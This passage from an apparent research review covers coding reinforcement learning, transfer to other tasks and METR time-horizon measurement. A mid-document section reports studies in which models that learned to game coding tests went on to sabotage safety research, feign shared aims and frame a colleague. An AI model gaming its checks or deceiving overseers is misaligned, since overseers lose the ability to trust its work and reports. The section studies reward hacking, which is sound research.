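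In *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) directly tested the effect of multi-turn training on school mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model. A model trained on single answers did as well over eight turns as one trained with repeated tries, and the multi-turn training made single answers worse. This decline was smaller when a correct answer earned less reward on later turns, which fits the results of mixed-budget training. Liu and colleagues also argue that earlier studies made an unfair comparison by testing multi-turn models on linked attempts and single-turn models on independent ones.

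Their own comparison has a weakness too. They set the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero, so eight independent answers should be nearly identical. The test is therefore weak evidence about the value of fresh attempts.

Much of the disagreement comes from how much information the replies give the model. In the school mathematics study, the model received only a message that its answer was wrong and that it should reflect and try again, so it could do little except try something different. Test results contain more information, and Gehring and colleagues' experiment with unrelated results shows that trained models depend on relevant ones.

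The evidence best fits the view that recovery combines a habit with an ability. The habit is treating a failure as a reason to change course. Small models can lose it when training rewards only single answers and regain it when training includes replies to their answers. The ability is reasoning about what the failure means. Coding RL in a terminal trains both, and in a repository the reasoning is probably harder to learn, since a model that drops its first idea about kernS still has to find a better one.

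## Do skills and habits learned on coding tasks carry over to other work?

Most of the gains in experiments so far came on tasks much like the training tasks, where we would expect improvement whether reinforcement learning on code trains reasoning or agency. The evidence on transfer to other long interactive jobs is recent and comes largely from one company, Surge AI.

### Six outside benchmarks

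Mehta and colleagues tested Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model from Moonshot AI with about a trillion parameters, on six benchmarks before and after training it for one pass over Surge's 1,700 expert-written tasks. Four of the benchmarks appeared after Surge had collected its tasks, and a check found no overlap between the training tasks and any of the six. The DeepSWE benchmark in the table is unrelated to the agent DeepSWE-Preview.

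| Benchmark | What it asks for | Solved before training | Solved after training | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes that change several files in real projects | 439 of 731 (60.1%) | 474 of 731 (64.8%) | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | New features in 91 projects | 35 of 113 (31.0%) | 49 of 113 (43.4%) | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line jobs | 60 of 89 (67.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 0.028 |
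| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder and longer command-line jobs | 1 of 74 (1.4%) | 8 of 66 (12.1%) | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0 of 66 (0.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems, such as a copy of a software product | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 5 of 20 (25.0%) | 0.089 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if training had made no difference. Three of the six gains have p-values above the usual threshold of 0.05. A strict correction for making six comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.008, and no p-value in the table is below that.

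The evidence that the model improved is stronger when the results are pooled. Mehta and colleagues combined the five independent sets of tasks, counting Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 as one, and found a p-value of about 0.0007 and a pooled gain of 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 11.0). For the three independent sets that appeared after Surge had collected its tasks, the p-value was 0.004. The model very probably improved, but the size of the gain on any one benchmark is uncertain. On SWE-Marathon, the interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 42.

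SWE-Marathon is still the most interesting of the six because its tasks are much longer than any in training. Agents may work for up to ten hours on a task, and experts estimate that some of the builds would take a person up to 400 hours. The model ran in Claude Code on SWE-Marathon and in another unfamiliar harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so its gains on those two benchmarks can't come from familiarity with the training harness. The other four used a harness much like the one in training.

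### A way of finishing work

When Surge ran the original model on DeepSWE, many of its 83 failed attempts came close to succeeding. The median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests of the requested feature, and 84% broke nothing that had worked before. Mehta and colleagues then read pairs of attempts at tasks that only the trained model had solved, and sorted the original model's mistakes into four groups.

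Sometimes the model missed a requirement. One task listed 20 requirements for a web framework, and the model met nearly all of them but defined two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. In other cases it tested only what it had built. When it was asked to support default values in two kinds of function definition, it handled one kind and wrote tests only for that kind.

The model also broke things that should have stayed the same. To stop a website's pages from shifting, for example, it deleted two components it had been told to preserve. In the last group, the model's checks shared its mistake. On a physics task, it treated a two-dimensional problem as one-dimensional, then tested its program on data built from the same assumption.

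The trained model avoided these mistakes on the same tasks. For the physics problem, it chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and checked whether its program recovered that solution. For a decompression program, it first wrote a compressor so it would have something to decompress.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that the training taught "a way of finishing work" and little new knowledge of programming. The training's effect on SWE-Marathon fits this conclusion, since the training contained no multi-hour builds. The researchers also link each change to the training tasks. For example, the model couldn't see the tests that would score it, so an attempt that tested the whole request was more likely to earn a high reward.

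These habits are partly reasoning and partly agency. A model could learn from single-turn tasks to carry 20 requirements through to the end, or to list what must not change. It could hardly learn to build and run its own checks without an environment to run them in. Comparing the model with a copy trained only on single-turn tasks might have separated the two, but Surge did not train one.

### Reasons for caution

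Surge sells training tasks of this kind, so it benefits from evidence that a small, expensive set of them improves a model broadly. Mehta and colleagues did not train a second model for comparison on cheaper tasks extracted automatically from GitHub, so the gains may come from well-graded coding RL in general rather than expert-written tasks in particular.

Mehta and colleagues also trained the model once and ran each benchmark once. Their statistics account for luck in which tasks a model solves, but not for luck in the training run. Two of the baselines are public scores that other organizations measured. On DeepSWE, Surge's own run of the original model solved 30 tasks, while the public leaderboard lists 35 in the same harness. Their main result uses the higher figure, which makes the gain look smaller. They did not run the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 themselves, but two outside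 evaluators got nearly the same score for it, 67.4% and 67.0%.

The account of the four mistakes rests on weaker evidence than the scores do. Mehta and colleagues read only pairs in which the trained model succeeded and the original failed, the cases most likely to make training look good. They do not count how often each mistake occurred before and after training, or describe tasks that the original model solved and the trained model failed.

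All six benchmarks are also coding or terminal work. Terminal-Bench 3 includes tasks from science, hardware and media, but the model does them by typing commands, as it did in training. The results therefore show transfer to new and longer tasks of a familiar kind, but not whether the model would be any better at other kinds of work, such as planning a conference.

### Why did the attempts get shorter?

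After training, the length of the model's median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. This seems to conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding that multi-turn training helps when a model has many turns and can hurt when it has few.

Zhu and colleagues imposed a limit and measured how well the model did under it, while Surge gave the model plenty of steps and counted how many it took. A model that finishes sooner when it has plenty of steps can still do badly if a developer cuts it off at 30. Even 98 steps is more than twice the largest budget Wang and Ammanabrolu tried on repositories, which was 40 tool calls.

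The feedback during training also differed. Zhu and colleagues' models could submit a careless first program without penalty and learn from the test results. Surge's hidden tests ran only once, after the attempt ended, so the model had to find its own mistakes. This would explain why Zhu and colleagues' training produced sloppy first attempts and Surge's apparently did not.

Model size may also matter. Zhu and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that often needed many corrections, whereas Kimi K2.7 Code could already do most of each job and may have had wasted steps to cut. The number of steps is also a rough measure of effort, because a model can think more or run several commands in a single step.

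A direct test would be to run both versions of Kimi on DeepSWE with limits of, say, 25, 50 and 100 steps. If the trained version did better at every limit, it would have learned to work more efficiently. If it did better only at the highest limit, it would still depend on having many steps available, even though its attempts are shorter.

### From code to the web

A more demanding test is whether coding RL improves interactive work that isn't coding. In *SkyRL-Agent*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025) used only reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, which DeepSWE-Preview also started from, on about 4,500 repository tasks. The model's pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified rose from 24.4% to 39.4%. They report that it also improved at command-line jobs, difficult questions that require web searches, and WebArena, where a model completes tasks on websites.

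Agency training should produce this pattern, but so might practice at writing correct tool calls, which web searches also require, or better reasoning, which could improve the model's choice of searches. The result doesn't separate these explanations without a comparison to a copy of the model trained on single-turn tasks.

Transfer seems to weaken as tasks differ more from those used in training. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small Qwen model only on repository tasks with few tests, then evaluated it on harder tasks with more tests. It gained 4.8 points on tasks with a medium number of tests, about as much as a model trained on such tasks (4.7). On tasks with the most tests, it gained 3.6 points, compared with 8.8 for a model trained on those. In another experiment, training on a single project raised success across five projects from 4% to 11%, while training on all five raised it to 22%.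 The evaluation sets were small, so these figures are rough.

Wang and Ammanabrolu also found a case where training in one domain hurt performance in another. They trained models to imitate successful play in a text game about household chores, then continued training them with reinforcement learning in a text adventure game. They also tried the reverse. In both directions, performance collapsed soon after the reinforcement learning began. They suspect that each game had taught the model a narrow set of actions that did not suit the other.

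Training on a wider range of tasks may protect against this. In the chores game, a model trained on four types of chore scored 19 points higher on a fifth type than a model trained only on that type. Coding RL on one kind of bug in one language may therefore carry over less to other work than the same amount of training on varied projects.

### From office work to code

Surge also found evidence of transfer in the opposite direction, from office work to coding. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5 on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars, web research and planning. A typical successful attempt took 30 to 40 turns. An example of such work is reviewing a company's software subscriptions and recommending which to renew, renegotiate or cancel.

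None of the training tasks was in software engineering, yet the trained model improved on software benchmarks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report the wider set of results from the same experiment in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | The same kind as in training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
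| Toolathlon | Long jobs that use several tools | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 | Calling functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Command-line jobs | 44.9% | 47.7% |

Qwen's 5.8-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro from office training is about 42 more tasks out of 731. Its gain on Terminal-Bench 2 is only two or three of the 89 tasks in the revised version. In Surge's other study, coding RL raised Kimi's SWE-Bench Pro score by 4.7 points, slightly less than Qwen's gain. Kimi started from 60.1% and had already learned much of what Qwen lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that office work is better training for code.

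The model also worked differently on code. Ritchie and colleagues compared its attempts with the original model's on all 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The share of attempts that ran a standard test program rose from 37.5% to 73.3%. When searching a project, the model retrieved about as much text as before, but the repeated share fell from 22.5% to 14.3%. Its repairs added an average of 112 lines, compared with 416 before training.

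Ritchie and colleagues describe the change as better "goal-directed execution", meaning that the model sets sensible smaller goals, keeps track of what it has found, remembers the larger aim, and checks results. For example, in one office task, the model had to work out how often clicks on a home page led to store visits. The original model divided clicks by visits, got rates above 100%, noticed that this was odd, and carried on. The trained model divided visits by clicks. On a SWE-Bench Pro task, the original model wrote a correct change, then undid part of it to satisfy an old test that contradicted the request. The trained model recognized that the test was out of date.

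The categories in this study resemble the four mistakes in the coding study, but this is weak confirmation because the same research group devised both lists, mainly from pairs that only the trained model had solved. Ritchie and colleagues did not compare their model with one trained with the same effort on coding tasks, and they trained it only once.

The training was also closer to coding than its subject matter suggests, because it gave the model some practice with terminals and the command shell, which coding agents use. Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated 3,000 successful attempts at the same office tasks by Kimi K2.6, a stronger agent. It may have learned some of its careful checking from those examples, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning.

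The reward also encouraged the model to keep trying. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn up to 0.40 for making several tool calls, using a variety of tools and ending normally. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* acknowledges that some of the gains may come from a greater willingness to attempt and finish tasks. This explains the rise in testing least well, because the reward did not explicitly include testing.

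Performance stopped improving during a second training pass through the 363 tasks and fell during a third, perhaps because the model had begun to fit those tasks too closely.

Training without interaction can also produce some of what looks like persistence. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which a model practiced following detailed lists of requirements in single answers. Its largest gain, 22.1 points, was in remembering instructions over a multi-turn conversation. Ritchie and colleagues include remembering the request among the abilities that make up goal-directed execution, so a developer can strengthen at least some of those abilities without a terminal.

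Surge did not test its coding-trained Kimi on office work, and neither of its experiments included laboratory science. The evidence that coding RL helps with computer use comes mainly from the web tasks in *SkyRL-Agent*. Transfer between coding and other long interactive work is plausible in both directions, but few experiments have demonstrated it, and those lack the controls needed to identify its cause.

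### When the habit is gaming the tests

A model can also learn bad habits from coding tasks. If the tests have a weakness, it may earn the reward without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking or gaming. The risk for developers is that the habit spreads to work without tests.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2025 using coding environments from the company's own model training. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), once the model had learned to game the tests, it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users, tried to sabotage safety research, and pretended to share its developers' aims. None of this had earned a reward in training. When a narrow bad habit spreads into general misbehavior, researchers call it emergent misalignment.

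Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Wei and colleagues used for single-turn repair. They made the tests wrong for 103 programming problems, so that an honest solution would fail, and told the model in the prompt about the weaknesses in the grading. After 24 rounds of training, the models that learned to game the grading did so almost every time. Their misbehavior outside coding rose at about the same point in training as the gaming. It did not rise in models that never learned to game the grading.

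The tests of misbehavior had little to do with programming. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. So a habit learned on programming problems changed how the model behaved in an office setting, where it could choose its actions.

How much other misbehavior spread from test gaming depended on how the prompt presented the gaming. When the training instructions described gaming as acceptable in that setting, the model still gamed the tests, but its scores for other misbehavior stayed close to those of models that had never learned to game tests. This method, called inoculation prompting, had also worked for Anthropic. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit.

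Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same attitude in advance by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described gaming as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model came to speak well of gaming, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents. The model's stated opinion of gaming was a poor guide to how the habit would spread.

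### Does gaming always spread?

Yudelson and Ivanov found much less misbehavior in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120b on varied coding tasks with weak grading. They gave neither model any documents about the weaknesses, so the models had to find them by trial and error. Both learned to game the tests, and GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. On six tests of broader misbehavior from the Anthropic study, the models' scores stayed at about zero, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed even before training.

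They also summarize an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to reproduce Anthropic's result with open models. AISI found consistent gaming but inconsistent misbehavior elsewhere.

| Study | How the model learned of the weaknesses | Misbehavior beyond gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Training documents | Strong and consistent |
| AISI, 2026 | Training documents | Occasional, at low rates |
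| Jose and Stastny, main runs | Hints in the prompt | Clear rise once gaming began |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Trial and error | Almost none |

Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about gaming may lead a model to treat it as a single character trait, perhaps that of a malicious character, while a model that discovers many separate tricks may learn only the tricks. The table loosely fits that idea. Jose and Stastny's main runs used no such documents, so documents can't be necessary, though the hints they used may have had a similar effect. The studies also differ in models, tasks and training methods.

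The choice of model is probably not the whole explanation. Yudelson and Ivanov report that both of their models became broadly misaligned when trained to imitate bad examples. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes another experiment where reinforcement learning produced broad misbehavior in open models, even with reward signals that seemed harmless. Yudelson and Ivanov also acknowledge that their own training may have been too short or too weak.

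In their study, the trained models gamed new tasks more often than the untrained ones, especially when the tasks resembled software work. The finding most relevant to agency is that in unfamiliar environments the trained models tended to try their first idea and then stop, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easier way to score. Yudelson and Ivanov found a set of learned tricks and a mild inclination to use them, rather than the general drive to seek reward they had expected, which would have scored well in training. A small training penalty for long attempts may have taught the models to give up early.

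## How far do measured task horizons depend on coding?

METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a model can complete, and almost all the tasks it uses are software work. If models do well on these tasks because developers train them on software work, their time horizons may overstate how well they would do at legal or laboratory work.

### From timed people to one number

Kwa and colleagues timed the tasks by hiring professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and asking them to work as quickly as they could. The first suite had 170 tasks from three collections.

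| Collection | Tasks | Time for a skilled person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working from examples |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Repair a neural network whose internal representations of words have been scrambled |

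The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. The geometric mean keeps one very slow person from dominating the figure. Failed attempts are left out, though on HCAST and RE-Bench only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

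The measure deliberately excludes how much a person must know before starting. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with one of Kwa's co-authors, the host objects that multiplying two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take the same time for people who can do them, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replies that exam-style benchmarks already measure that kind of difficulty, and that models that do very well on them still struggle with tasks like booking a flight. He hopes that setting expertise aside brings the measure closer to the number of actions a task takes, and so to "something like agency", but he doesn't claim that it succeeds. One of the longest tasks, an attack on a modified version of an old cryptographic function, depends more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

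Each agent attempts every task several times. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail, and where a task has a graded score, it sets the pass mark at the level that people reached. It then fits a curve for each agent:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

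Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86. The curve predicts that it will succeed on 86% of attempts at a fifteen-minute task, 80% at a 24-minute task and 23% at an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, and that the two grew at almost the same rate.

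The curve averages over tasks that vary a great deal. METR at first estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Something other than length evidently has a large effect on whether the model succeeds, and similarity to its training is an obvious candidate.

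### How closely the suite resembles the training

Rein says that METR chose software partly because the dangers it worries about most, such as AI speeding up AI research, depend on skill in programming and security. AI developers had also focused on this work, and a computer can check the results, which is hard for a short story.

He accepts that the choice may overstate models' general ability. But he argues that if the training methods behind the gains are general, developers can apply them to other work once doing so becomes profitable. This argument depends on the same methods working elsewhere, whereas the transfer experiments depend on coding skill carrying over by itself. Reinforcement learning requires a way to score results, so the argument is much stronger for bookkeeping, which is easier to score, than for choosing a research topic.

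The features that suit a task to METR's suite also suit it to coding RL. METR wants tasks that are self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a program can check. In longer tasks, the agent works through many steps in an environment with tools, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR runs some models in Claude Code or in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, and reviewers look for attempts that gamed the scoring. Apart from the very short tasks, an attempt in METR's suite is much like a training rollout, except that the model isn't updated afterward.

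This kind of similarity could raise a model's horizon without making it much better at other work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the first suite had only six tasks that took people between two and four hours, mostly security contests, and that descriptions of every HCAST task were public. A developer could therefore train on security contests to improve its model's results in the range that then separated the leading models. This made the horizon easy to influence, but it doesn't show that any developer did so.

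Models do better on MirrorCode, another set of programming tasks, than on METR's main suite. METR suggests that this may be because MirrorCode tasks have precise specifications that an agent can check its work against, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks. If training is the reason, the models' advantage should shrink on precisely specified work of an unfamiliar kind, whereas it should persist there if the specifications are the reason. Both explanations may be true, since developers need checkable specifications to build the training tasks.

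### Looking for the tasks that suit models

In 2026, one researcher tested such explanations on METR's data by placing GPT-5.4 in each HCAST and RE-Bench task's environment and having it rate about 25 properties of the task. These included whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether known approaches were enough to solve the task, and whether the task resembled those developers use to train leading models.

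The researcher then calculated how far four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI departed from their fitted curves. For example, a model that always solves a task on which its curve predicts 80% success does 20 percentage points better than the task's length suggests. If easy checking or familiar methods help models, they should exceed their predicted success rates more often on tasks with those properties.

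The three combinations of task properties that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a wider set, only the property of needing nothing beyond known approaches reached statistical significance, and it barely did so, on one of three measures.

This is weak evidence against the importance of training. Nearly every task in the suite is a software job that a program can grade, so the suite includes little of the work that models would be expected to do badly. GPT-5.4 also had to guess what companies train on, and runs that succeed by cheating count as failures, even though the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. The researcher still thinks that much of the unevenness depends on how close a task is to training and whether a solution can be improved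 in small steps, but the analysis does not establish either.

### How firm are the figures?

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 137 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from 290 to 320. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. GPT-5's measured horizon thus grew by more than half, although the model had not changed and the old and new tasks were similar kinds of work.

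In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which limits how extreme the fitted values can become. The correction cut recent models' figures by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Estimating a horizon requires failures as well as successes, so when a model solves most of the suite, its horizon depends on a small number of very long tasks.

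The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. Accounting for failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail probably takes longer than the successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since most of these errors shift all the models' horizons together. The trend itself could be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

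A steady doubling of the horizon also need not mean steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, but rises roughly evenly elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This limits how much the early part of the trend can show about sustained work.

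### Less tidy software work

Measured horizons seem to depend on the kind of task even within software. Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy tasks. Clean software tasks therefore seem to exaggerate what a model can do at a given date more than they exaggerate how fast models improve.

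A measured horizon depends on whose completion times are used, as well as on the tasks. Kwa and colleagues tested models on a small set of changes to METR's own code, and found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The models' actual success rates matched those predicted from their horizons only when the researchers used the contractors' times. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours, and expects someone who knows the project to be faster.

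Differences in human time estimates may also explain why horizons calculated from SWE-bench Verified doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's estimates, which reflect people familiar with the code, are too low for the easier bugs. The models might also have benefited from familiarity with public bug reports, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

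METR later found that agents' success drops substantially when reviewers judge the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic check. A maintainer may reject a fix that passes its tests. Coding RL can easily leave this kind of failure uncorrected because the usual reward doesn't measure it.

### Other domains

METR has also compared horizons across domains. It found that they grow exponentially outside software too, but at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. This suggests that software is a reasonable guide to the direction of progress in other domains but a poor guide to their current horizons. If a domain's horizon is a hundredth of software's and both double every seven months, that domain will reach software's present level in a little under four years, since a hundredfold increase takes 6.6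 doublings.

That calculation depends on the two rates staying equal, and Epoch AI gives a reason to doubt that they will. It found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, the natural targets for reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models work without outside tools, although Epoch AI had too little earlier data for a firm comparison. Reinforcement learning may have made models improve faster at software than at other work, as well as giving them a higher starting level. If so, the gap would be widening, and the software horizon would be a worse guide to other work each year.

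METR has begun to measure work that is harder to check. On 20 November 2026, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of public models whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the results on judgment were weaker. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

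Models are still improving at such work. METR rated the best recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff. These grades don't provide a doubling time, so nobody can yet say whether models' judgment is a few months or many years behind their software skills.

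### Research tasks inside AI companies

Company records of real work offer another check on the suite. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. The first two rows of the table give these estimates. The last two give the horizons that METR's formula implies if each group is represented by its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

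| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

These horizons are rough because the curve is fitted to only two success rates, the minimum needed, and the 80% values lie far below the range of the data. The 50% horizon doubles in about five months, close to the pace on METR's suite, while the 80% horizon barely changes. The agents became much more likely to finish long jobs but gained little reliability on short ones.

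In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the 80% threshold. After adjusting OpenAI's data for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, he also gets a horizon of about 16 minutes, and he puts Google's equivalent at about nine. He finds that estimates for the same companies' models based on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability, which tracked METR's horizons closely in the past, are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam reports that the gap is growing. He thinks benchmarks favor tidy tasks because a computer must be able to grade them.

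Part of that gap comes from comparing different people. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the project, METR's contractors would need several times longer for the same work. Kwa and colleagues' factor of 5 to 18 would reduce the 33-fold gap for OpenAI to between about twofold and sevenfold, but that factor comes from a small set of tasks. Naam allows for a difference of up to tenfold and still finds most of the forecasts far too high. His benchmark figures are also projections, because the leading models have passed the range that METR can measure reliably. On the chart that Naam reproduces, the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is four hours, or 15 times his figure for OpenAI.

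Researchers' choice of work could also lower the company figures. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer jobs of the same length, and the success rate would then rise more slowly than the agents' ability. This possibility doesn't support a forecast that agents can do days of real research unaided, but it makes the slow growth at 80% less conclusive.

OpenAI's breakdown by type of work suggests that models aren't always best at coding. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Some of the difference may come from task length, which the breakdown doesn't hold constant. But the lowest rate was for software engineering, the subject on which developers have trained models most heavily. A long horizon on METR's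 suite is better evidence about software work with a clear request and a reliable test than about software work in general.

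## Can growth in task horizons be divided between reasoning and agency training?

Task horizons on software work have grown faster since 2024 than they did before. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's series sped up by about 40% in October 2024, and that its own general index of AI capability went from gaining about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024. Forecasters want to know how much of this acceleration came from better reasoning and how much from better agency, because the two have different implications for work outside software. The answer depends heavily on how they divide coding tasks between reasoning and agency training.

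### Why did growth speed up?

Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and with leading developers' greater use of reinforcement learning. Since these came together, we can't separate their effects by date. But OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, five months after the break in Epoch AI's index, so either something else started the faster growth or the break is hard to date.

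Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in task horizons to reasoning, tool use and reliability together. As part of their evidence, they read a sample of failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1 and sorted them by cause.

| Main reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 failures) | o1 (32 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
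| Poor planning or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The biggest improvement is that o1 rarely repeated a failed action. Recovering from mistakes could count as either reasoning or agency. The table also can't show that reasoning stayed the same, because o1 solved more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones.

### More training or longer thinking?

Reasoning models write much more than earlier models before they answer. Their gains could therefore come from what they learned in training or from the extra computation they use on each question, which researchers call inference scaling.

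Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI tried to separate the two. They estimated how much more pre-training an older model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times more to match o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that 3.7 was the same model with reasoning training added. About half the gain remained with 3.7's thinking switched off, so they credited that half to training and the rest to the thinking 3.7 does when answering.

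But 3.7 Sonnet wrote about twice as much as 3.5 Sonnet even with its thinking off. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He plotted 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the length of its answers and measured how many percentage points 3.5 Sonnet fell below that line. The gap is what training added at equal length.

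| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These percentages come from single-answer tests in mathematics and science, so they provide little evidence about repository work. They also don't divide the gain between two independent causes. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of long chains of thought. On that view, the training works through longer thinking, so the second column of the table shows an effect of training as much as the first does.

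Ord also estimates from OpenAI's charts that a model needs about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to gain what it would get from 100 times more thinking. Epoch AI doubts that figure in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because a better training algorithm can more than double the return. It agrees with Ord that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but adds that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not have done before with any amount of thinking time, including many of METR's.

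### Is the longer horizon bought with more computing?

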